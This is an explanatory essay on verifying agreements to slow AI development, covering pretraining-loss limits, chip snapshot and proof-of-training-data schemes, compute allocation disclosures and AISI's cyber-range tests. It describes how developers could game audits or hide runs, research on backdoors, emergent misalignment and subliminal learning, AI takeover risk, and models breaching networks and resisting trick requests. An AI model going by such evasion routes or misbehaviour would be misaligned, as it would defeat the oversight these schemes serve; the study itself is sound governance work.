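Larsen and colleagues accept that developers could game a limit on pretraining loss. A company would benefit from making its pretrained model look worse at prediction than it is, and loss can rise without much harm to the abilities the company cares about. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out anything its developer had hidden. Even an honest company might adopt a new training objective because it works better, and the old measure might then no longer describe the model fairly. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors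 to notice blatant gaming and think the parties could improve the rules over time. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately worsens its model's result on one particular test.

They worry more about the build-up of unused methods. A limit on loss restricts the models a company trains but not the research it does. Researchers would keep finding better ways to pretrain, and the company would save these methods for later. If it then broke the agreement, or the parties lifted the limit, it could catch up very quickly. Someone might also steal the methods and use them without any limit.

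Suppose a limit holds OpenAI at a pretraining loss of 0.76 for a year, while research and chip purchases continue as they did in 2026. At the rates in METR's analysis, when the limit ends the company could train a model with a loss about 0.156 lower, at roughly 0.60. It would skip the range from 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities, and nobody would have had the chance to stop and study an intermediate model. Successive limits would prevent this only if the parties kept to each one.

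Larsen and colleagues still prefer a limit to none. Other ways of slowing AI have the same problem in some form, since a company that shifts its chips away from research can shift them back. They think a build-up makes a limit harmful only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the delay, and that the parties could keep the burst small by lifting the limit gradually. They also think current pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Such a system could probably build stronger ones despite the limit, so they want the parties to add restrictions on post-training in time.

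The case for starting with an incomplete rule is persuasive as long as people treat it as a start. Slower pretraining would gain some time, and a shared test administered by a neutral body would give companies practice in opening their models to inspection. But governments might take compliance as proof that models' abilities had stopped growing, and OpenAI's record from 2024 and 2025 shows how much those abilities can grow while pretraining loss stays constant.

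To deal with the build-up, Larsen and colleagues would also limit research into better pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, goes further and argues that restricting models is the wrong approach and that an agreement must restrict AI research itself. A verifier can measure loss by running a fixed text through a model, but to enforce a limit on research it would have to know what a company's researchers and their AI agents were trying to discover.

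## What a fully verified training run would reveal

The most ambitious form of AI verification would let an inspector confirm how many operations a company used to train a model, on which data and in what order. Shavit (2023) drew up a detailed scheme for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit observed that a harmful model and a useful one can come from the same chips and may differ only in their code and data. Uranium centrifuges pose a similar problem because they can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, so international inspectors check how the owner runs the plant. Shavit wanted inspectors to do the same for large training runs.

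### Snapshots, records and reruns

A large model's weights don't fit in the memory of one chip, so each chip holds a piece of them and updates it at every training step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copies that piece to the company's own storage. It also computes a hash of the piece, a short string that would change if any part of the piece did. The firmware keeps the hash where the company can't alter it.

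The company keeps a record of every training run. It contains the training data in the order used, the settings, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved during training. When inspectors pick a chip, they read its serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect its hashes. The company must then produce a training record that leads to the matching portion of the weights. To protect trade secrets, it first hands over only hashes of the record. It reveals the full record later, on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

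Inspectors can't just repeat the whole run. That would take as much compute as the original, and tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic would make the two runs diverge. *SciCheck* (2026) adds that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end in different, equally valid models. Inspectors can therefore check only whether a result looks like something the declared procedure would produce.

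Shavit proposes rerunning short segments of the training run, an approach that builds on earlier work called proof of learning. The inspector loads one checkpoint, trains it on the declared data for the declared number of steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two should nearly match. The inspector has to judge how much difference to allow, since a strict tolerance will reject some honest runs and a loose one will accept some forged records.

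If all this worked, inspectors could enforce rules that they couldn't check from a compute total alone. Shavit's examples include rules about whether the training text contained code for exploiting software flaws and what share of training steps used reinforcement learning. Inspectors would also have the true final weights, so anyone testing the model would know it was the one the training run produced.

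### How many chips to inspect

Let *f* be the share of a company's chips that took part in a forbidden run and hold a snapshot from it. One randomly chosen chip misses the run with probability 1 − *f*, and *s* chips all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*s*</sup>. The chance of catching the run is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-f)^s$$

With *f* = 1% and *s* = 300, the chance that every inspection misses is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so inspectors would catch the run about 95% of the time. The result is almost the same whether the company owns 30,000 chips or a million, as long as 1% of them were involved. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock. At *f* = 0.1%, inspectors would catch the run only 26% of the time with 300 inspections, and would need about 3,000 to reach 95%.

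Shavit calculates *f* from the size of the run:

$$f = \frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-rT}\right)$$

*H* is the number of operations in the run, *a* the number one chip performs in a day, *T* the length of the run in days, *C* the number of chips the company owns, and *r* the number of snapshots per chip per day. The fraction is the share of the company's chips that the run needs. The bracket is the chance that a chip in the run has taken at least one snapshot, which is 95% after 30 days at one snapshot every ten days.

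Take a run of 10^25 operations on Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day at full speed. It needs about 3,900 chips for 30 days. For a company with 100,000 chips, *f* is 3.9% × 95%, or 3.7%, and inspectors who want a 90% chance of catching the run have to check about 62 chips a month. Shavit's own figures for the same 90% chance show how the work grows with the number of chips and shrinks with the size of the run:

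| Size of run (operations) | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

These odds apply only to runs of at least twice the stated size. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the company could have stopped training at that point. Inspectors can allow for this by setting their own threshold at half the legal limit.

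Assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a training run of 10^25 operations anywhere would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But this estimate is for a fixed number of operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, catching runs that reach the same capability would take about 1,400 inspectors a year later and 8,400 the year after.

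The formula also assumes a complete list of chips. Shavit proposes building this list by tracking chips from the factory, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable ones in 2023. But by then companies had bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the scheme requires. These kinds of chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish that work from training. Some chips would have to be exempt. A 95% chance of detection would therefore apply only to runs on chips that inspectors are allowed to monitor.

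### Proving which data went in

Shavit left largely open the problem of detecting a false training record, which a company that broke the rules might invent to match its snapshots. The known detection methods had weaknesses. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed two further checks. They called the goal "proof of training data", a procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider that a particular set of data produced a particular set of weights.

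Their first check uses a quirk of learning. A model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure this as

$$M(d,W) = \bar{L}_{\text{unseen}}(W) - L(d,W)$$

where *L*(*d*, *W*) is the loss on passage *d* of the model with weights *W*, and the first term is the same model's average loss on text it never trained on. If a model's average loss on unseen text is 3.2 and its loss on one passage is 2.9, then *M* is 0.3 for that passage. Across the passages in one stretch of training, *M* should on average be highest at the checkpoint that comes directly after it. An inspector can run 1% of the declared data through the checkpoints and see whether the peaks fall where the record puts them. Checkpoints that didn't come from real training lack the pattern.

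The second check stops a developer from training on one set of data and later finding another that fits the same checkpoints. Training normally starts from random weights and uses the data in random order. Choi and colleagues require the developer to derive both from a hash of the data. Changing a single character of the data would then produce an unrelated set of starting weights and order, so the memorisation peaks would no longer line up.

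Together the two checks use about 1.3% as much compute as the training run, plus whatever the inspector needs to rerun suspicious segments. In experiments they exposed records spliced together from two runs, records with invented checkpoints, and records that overstated the amount of training data. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. That is about 6.5 × 10^18 operations by the 6*ND* estimate, and the European threshold is about 1.5 million times higher. Memorisation was clearer in larger models, up to a billion parameters, so there is some reason to hope the method would work at full scale.

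The checks have no mathematical guarantee. Choi and colleagues call them an opening proposal and say they can't reliably detect small additions of undeclared data. The checks therefore can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves.

They also don't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its training data by attempting tasks, so nobody can hash that data before training begins. This was a small gap in 2023, but reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the difference between frontier models.

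### What exists and what is still a design

Two reports, from November 2024 and mid-2025, describe how far the field had come. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that the vast majority of its methods would need years of research before anyone could use them. For instance, rerunning parts of a declared workload requires a data centre that both governments trust with their secrets, which the report considers hard to achieve. It also argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

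Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are security features inside the chips, network taps that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power consumption. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way round every obstacle they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get past the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

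Both reports discuss compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the work they can explain and ask what the chips could have done in the remaining time. A site with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 90% of them, the other 30,000 are enough for 2.6 × 10^24 operations at the speed Shavit assumes. Four such months would be enough for a training run of 10^25 operations. The method can rule out a large violation only if inspectors can explain nearly everything the chips did.

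Engineers have since begun to build parts of such a system. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project at a government-funded research institute. The company is equipping two servers, each with eight H100 chips, to check claims about where the computing happens, what it is for, and which model is loaded. One target is to estimate compute from power use to within 10%. The institute runs its own team of attackers, who choose their tests without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. That independence is the most valuable part of the project, because almost nobody has seriously tried to break such equipment.

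Lucid Computing says the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and calls scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips an unsolved problem. At the speed Shavit assumes, sixteen H100s would take almost twenty years to perform 10^25 operations. None of the three claims concerns training data.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists training on agreed code and data among the claims that verifiers might one day check. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that recomputes a model's work on a rack of newer chips. More than 100 specialists met in May 2026 and focused on proving which model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that this looks achievable with current methods and lists evidence about training as a direction for future research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)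 offers a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, but does not address whether the declared work complies with any rule.

| Part of the scheme | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Memorisation test for declared data | Tried on models of up to a billion parameters |
| Recomputing a finished model's answers | Prototypes |
| Checks of location, workload and loaded model | Under construction and test on sixteen chips |
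| Recording all traffic in a cluster | Schematic design |
| Weight snapshots by chip firmware | Design |
| Neutral cluster that rival states both trust | Design |
| Proof of training data for reinforcement learning | Open problem |

### Nearly the same compute, different knowledge

Experiments can show how useful a full training record would be even before anyone can verify one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same design, changing only which documents were in the training data. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final phase with more specialised text.

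To make the filtered versions, O'Brien and colleagues listed terms common in papers on potentially dangerous biology. The simpler filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase. A less strict filter sent such documents to a small classifier, which let the harmless ones through.

They then tested each model on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. One version of the test shows the model four possible answers together. A harder version presents each answer separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. Random guessing scores 25% on either version. The last column gives the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

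| Filter | Biology, answers shown | Biology, answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then the gentler filter in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder test, filtering lowered the models' scores to roughly the level of guessing. General ability barely changed, and in the last row it rose slightly.

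Training each model took about 3.14 × 10^22 operations, and even the most compute-intensive filtering added only 0.83%. A power meter accurate to 10% could not detect the difference. The counting method changes the total far more, since the standard 6*ND* formula leaves out calculations that the chips repeated to save memory and gives only 2.3 × 10^22. An inspector who knew only the compute total would have to treat all the models alike, but one with a verified copy of the data could search it for the terms the filters used and find out which models were trained on the dangerous material.

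The experiment used small models, trained with about a three-hundredth of the compute at the European threshold. Filtering might achieve less in a much stronger model, which could work out some of the missing facts from general biology. The questions also test facts, and O'Brien and colleagues stress that such questions don't directly measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### What the data don't predict

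O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents that contained false biology, expecting them to suppress dangerous knowledge more than filtering alone. This gave no convincing improvement, and fine-tuning filtered models on such documents often raised their scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at guessing from the form of the questions. They had written the instructions for the documents, chosen the training data and kept a complete record, but they still predicted the result wrongly. Government inspectors reading someone else's record would probably do no better without testing the model.

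A model's capabilities also depend on the documents it can consult. O'Brien and colleagues tested models trained on data from which a subject had been filtered out, and the models did well on questions about that subject when given a passage containing the answer. A training record can show that a model never learned certain information, but the model may still be able to use that information if a search tool supplies it.

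### Changes after the recorded run

A verified record describes a model up to its last checkpoint, but anyone who holds the weights can train it further. Shavit's scheme deliberately leaves out fine-tuning and other small-scale training, which people can do on a few ordinary graphics cards. Policing such training would mean monitoring personal computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds.

*Deep Ignorance* shows that the original data still matter at this stage. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens about the dangerous subject, less than a thousandth of the original training text. The filtered models still had much less knowledge of the subject than models trained on unfiltered data and given a safeguard afterwards. Those added safeguards quickly failed even when the further training used only ordinary Wikipedia text. An inspector's findings about the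 original data would therefore be fairly durable, but findings about a later safeguard alone might soon be out of date. No safeguard in the study, including filtering, held up once a model had both further training and access to relevant documents.

Fine-tuning can also change what a model tends to do. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) studies cases in which training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave across a broad range of questions, though more on some than on others. Such training takes far less data than pretraining, and a verifier who measured compute would hardly notice it. A record of the fine-tuning data would at least show that the training took place. But the data cover only the narrow task, so an inspector could read all of them without learning how the model now answers other questions.

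Training loss doesn't reveal the problem either. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule in one such fine-tuning, looking for models that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They could partly predict how the model would behave on the test questions after fine-tuning from its internal activity on the same questions beforehand. Such forecasts may become useful, but an inspector would need to run the model to make them.

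### Lessons from another model

Developers often train models on text written by other models, and this text can pass on traits that a reader would not find in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers tell one model that it is obsessed with cats, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and then fine-tune a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes shows a preference for cats too, although its training data never mention them. Researchers have found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and have also seen it in smaller open-weight models.

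There is disagreement about how much this should worry an inspector. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be much weaker when developers train all of a model's weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation on the models where the effect is most reliable.

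Ordinary distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one's outputs, is the larger gap in what a training record shows about dangerous capabilities. A complete and honest record would include those outputs and identify the model that wrote them, but it would not include the compute and data used to train that stronger model. To judge what the small model might have gained, an inspector would also need the stronger model's record, which may belong to another company or country.

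### The run that nobody declared

Even the strongest possible proof about one training run can't show whether there was another. Baker and colleagues treat checking for other runs as a separate task with two parts. Inspectors must account for all the work in the data centres they know about and find any data centres that a state has hidden. Sampling helps with the first part. The second depends on tracking chips from the time they leave the factory, and on informants and intelligence agencies. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its equipment can't reveal what happens on undeclared chips.

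Nuclear inspectors also need different tools for different tasks. For example, satellites rather than seismometers exposed South Africa's test site. A hidden training run would still need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which intelligence agencies could look for. A finished model is much harder to find because, as Shavit notes, people can copy its weights without leaving a trace.

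## Compute disclosures that sort work by purpose

Rules about individual training runs don't cover the experiments that use much of a developer's compute, or the work AI agents do inside the company. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that companies account for all their compute. Each company would publish what share went to making AI more capable and what share went to other purposes, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The company could then promise to keep the capability share below a cap, or a government could require it to.

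The group calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any agreement to slow AI needs them, because a company can evade almost any rule by breaking it on unmonitored chips. Auditors would have to confirm that there are no hidden chips, as inspectors of training runs must, and also decide what each piece of computation is for.

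### From a log entry to a published share

In Dean and Larsen's procedure, the company first logs every job its chips perform, with the chip type, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For a research job, it also records the code, the datasets, and any AI agents or further jobs that the job started. For a customer's request, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange will be used for training. It also keeps the text of the exchange, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement.

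The company then converts all the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, for example because chips were spares or had broken down.

Companies could game the conversion to some extent. If the official ratio counts a new chip as two H100s, but the chip does as much research work as three, a company that moves its research to those chips will report a third less research than it is doing. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios.

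Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, verified by a third-party auditor. It would include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company says don't advance capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. Companies could start by including the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, but Dean and Larsen want it moved as soon as possible to a place where false statements carry real liability, such as financial filings. They expect executives who might be liable to check their own staff more carefully.

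### What the cap is meant to achieve

Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with an invented company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic reused for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
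| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows count as capabilities compute, so the total falls from 66% to 20%. Customers get most of what is freed.

Dean and Larsen estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, by a year. They call the estimate rough. It depends on how fast AI would have sped up AI research without a cap, which nobody can observe. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

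A simpler model suggests how much a cap might slow research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$P \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

Here *P* is the rate at which AI software improves, *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *C* is the compute available for research and development. A company that goes from 66% to 15% keeps about 23% of its research compute. If its labour doesn't change, progress continues at

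$$0.227^{0.45} \approx 0.51$$

of the old rate. Losing more than three quarters of the compute would therefore only halve the speed. The effect would probably be larger in practice, because AI agents doing capabilities research also run on compute that counts towards the cap. If all research labour shrank in proportion, progress would fall to 23% of the old rate.

A cap on the share of compute used for AI research also loosens as a company buys chips. If its total compute doubled every year, 15% of the new total would equal 66% of the original after a little over two years. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider another rule, which lets a company use a model for AI research only once it is a set number of months old. They rate caps as about as good or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately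 and a lag has more lasting benefits.

The case for giving the freed compute to customers is less obvious. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a regulator can take compute for safety research from customers, from capabilities research or from both. In the model, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial risk was lower. The best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

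Those percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research pays off, and the regulator in the model can delay each new capability only up to a deadline, so they are a weak argument against longer delays. Gan also found that committing to fixed shares in advance does little harm unless safety work advances capabilities too. In real laboratories it often does, which makes it so difficult to sort jobs by purpose.

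### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it allocated its compute from 13 to 20 July. About 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Of the compute used for AI-driven research and development, about 12% went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* misreported the 12% as AI-driven work's share of all research compute.

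Anthropic considers its estimates conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers. The company also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so IT之家 cautions against reading the percentage as a measure of its total safety effort.

The two sets of figures have different denominators. Dean and Larsen divide by all of a company's compute, including what serves customers or sits idle, while Anthropic divides only by what it spends on research and development. On Anthropic's basis, the 4% for other research in the invented company's first column becomes

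$$\frac{4}{64+4} \approx 5.9\%$$

which is almost exactly Anthropic's figure. The categories don't match perfectly either, since Dean and Larsen's 4% can include research that has nothing to do with safety. Nobody can convert Anthropic's 6% into a share of all its compute without knowing how much went to research in the first place.

A single week can also be unrepresentative. If a large training run had doubled Anthropic's research compute that week, the same safety work would have come to 3%. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate a slowdown, and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

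EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Auditors would probably find the limit on agents easier to check, because a log can record whether an agent or a person started a job. They would still have to watch for people who start jobs on an agent's behalf.

### Whether a log reveals a purpose

One entry in Dean and Larsen's sample log shows 12,400 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, spent running a program called evals.py on a collection called rl-envs-v2. An auditor might guess that someone was testing a model on a set of reinforcement learning tasks. The same program and data could be used to find out whether the model cheats or to find the tasks that would teach the next model most.

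Training runs are just as hard to sort by purpose. Suppose a company rewards a model for finding and fixing mistakes in the code it writes. This training makes the model's work safer to rely on, but it also makes the model a better programmer. The run would be the same whether a safety team or a product team ordered it.

Dean and Larsen propose disregarding the aim. They count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, so all of that run would count towards the cap. Negotiators similarly disregarded purpose when they applied the 150-kiloton limit to peaceful nuclear explosions. But seismologists could estimate an explosion's yield, whereas a reviewer has to predict what an experiment will contribute to future models.

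Taken literally, "any" effect would cover nearly all AI research. Dean and Larsen define the remaining category to include research with *minimal* effects on capabilities, so someone has to decide what counts as minimal. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases, but they think this matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from compute labeled as something else.

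Westover and Sheffield (2026) give a fuller definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want reasonable experts to agree on how to classify an activity even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities, and they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They note that counting everything a company does would meet all their criteria, but they make exceptions because companies can then use the remaining compute for safety and because outside access spreads knowledge of what models can do.

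Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if reviewers find the exceptions too hard to apply. That would settle many disputes over how to label work, but safety researchers would then have to compete with capabilities researchers for the same 15%.

An earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), mostly avoids the question. It suggests, for example, that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving customers and 25% to safety work done in the open. Companies would publish the code and results from that 25%, with limited exceptions, and auditors would check only that the work was public. A company would have little reason to hide capabilities research there, because its rivals could read it.

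Publication is a better basis for an audit than a judgement about purpose because it is easy to confirm. However, publishing a method that turned out to improve capabilities would make it available to every other developer. Some safety research, such as work on biological weapons, would also be dangerous to publish, and auditors would have to judge which projects to exempt.

### Customers, samples and the 6% error

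In the invented company, serving customers grows from 19% of compute to 51%, so it becomes the largest category in which research could be hidden. Dean and Larsen count customer traffic as capabilities compute if the company trains on it or on a paraphrase of it. But the company may not decide to train on a conversation until months later, after it has published the disclosure for that period. Auditors would then have to trace training data back to old log entries and correct the earlier figures.

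Customers may also do AI research themselves. Lifland warns that an outsider could use a company's models for such research and pass the results back, or that the company could do its own research on a competitor's model. Both would look like ordinary sales in the seller's log. If the customer had a zero-data-retention agreement, an auditor would have no text to read. Dean and Larsen would have each company state explicitly that it does no capabilities research on outside computers and does not mislabel any of its own. This would make it easier to punish a company for lying but would not help auditors detect the lie.

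The 30 published project descriptions would give outsiders some check on the labels. Suppose that a tenth of the compute labelled as other research really went to capabilities. The chance that at least one mislabelled project appears among the 30 is

$$1-0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

But the company writes the descriptions. If readers recognise only one in five of the mislabelled projects that they see, the chance of exposing any falls to

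$$1-0.98^{30} \approx 45\%$$

Better reviewers would help much more than better sampling, and they would need to see the code.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that the additional auditing they propose could still limit the error to about 6%, though they say they aren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

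If the error is six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. By Greenblatt's formula, with labour unchanged, its research would go about 16% faster than if it kept to the cap. That would be tolerable, since most of the slowdown would remain. It is much less certain that auditors could keep the error that low, because they would have to recognise capabilities research labelled as something else.

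### A company's speed and its models' abilities

Allocation figures do help in assessing the speed of AI progress. METR attributed about 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself, but Tadepalli argues that the share is below half after accounting for the research compute Anthropic would have added to keep up with its faster researchers. If Tadepalli is right, restricting compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

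The share of compute a company spends on capabilities research does not show what its existing models can do. A company that cuts that share from 66% to 15% keeps every model it trained before the cut. It could report 0% while selling access to a model that can break into defended networks, and the compute freed by the cap would let more customers use that model. Two companies that both report 15% may also differ tenfold in how many chips they own.

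Westover and Sheffield's definitions also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This is sensible for measuring pace, because such jobs do little to advance the frontier, but a small job can change what one model will help people do. By the 6*ND* estimate, the fine-tuning that defeated added safeguards in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments took about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per model, which one H100 at full speed could do in under four hours. A job of that size would be too small to show up in a large company's rounded totals.

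The AI Futures Project proposes measuring capabilities as well as compute allocation. Lifland calls capability measurements highly desirable for every proposal to slow AI. Lifland and colleagues would have the government test models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the required shares of compute based on the models' scores on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

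## Tests that measure dangerous abilities directly

Training compute, pretraining loss and shares of compute are all proxies for what a model can do. Negotiators could instead limit the abilities themselves. OpenAI already has a rule of this kind for its own models. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

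A model's ability to attack a network is easier to test than most other dangerous abilities. Testers can build a network and see whether a model can break into it, but they can't let someone build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government's science department, has run such cyber tests on several generations of models.

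### A network with no planted way in

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then built harder networks, and the hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to build. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, which contained a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy requires a model to discover a way in that its builders didn't put there.

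AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. Constantin reports the times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on this network. A model with a 78% success rate would do that only about 5% of the time, so Astra's true success rate is probably higher. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the Critical threshold.

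AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, whereas the public versions refuse many requests. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber work, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Disabling the safeguards was the right choice for measuring ability, because refusals limit what a customer can get from a model but don't limit OpenAI, or a government that takes control of the weights.

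The network also had no security team, so Zero Energy didn't require the model to evade detection. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the result doesn't show that someone could use the public model to break into a real company. Defenders who notice an intruder can cut off its access, and some evidence suggests this would be an obstacle for the model. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

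A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which may explain some of their success. The results are strong evidence that the models can work their way through a hardened network while nobody is watching, and weaker evidence that they could do so against an alert defender.

Zero Energy has also become much less useful for measuring ability. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the network, but its successors did every time, so the test can now rank those newer models only by time and cost. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to remain unsolved for much longer. A treaty that relied on such tests would need a steady supply of new ones, and the parties would have to agree that each was a fair replacement for the last.

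### A score belongs to a budget

Letting a model compute for longer often raises its test score, whereas adding seismic stations only makes the estimate of an explosion's yield more precise. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examines the effect of longer computation by giving models different token budgets, which cap how much text a model can process and write during a task. A model can use its budget on one long attempt, in which it explores and corrects its mistakes, or on several shorter ones, any of which might succeed.

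About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks needed budgets of at least 10 million tokens for models to solve them, and some needed 50 million. The newest models still gained from budgets above 100 million. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. Raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved results on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%.

Long tasks need larger budgets. AISI compared the time a skilled person would take over a task with the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve it, using 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. The relation was roughly

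$$T \propto h^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.7 \le \alpha \le 1.0$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *h* the human time. A task ten times as long therefore takes between five and ten times as many tokens. If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task takes between 16 million and 40 million. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that governments worry about.

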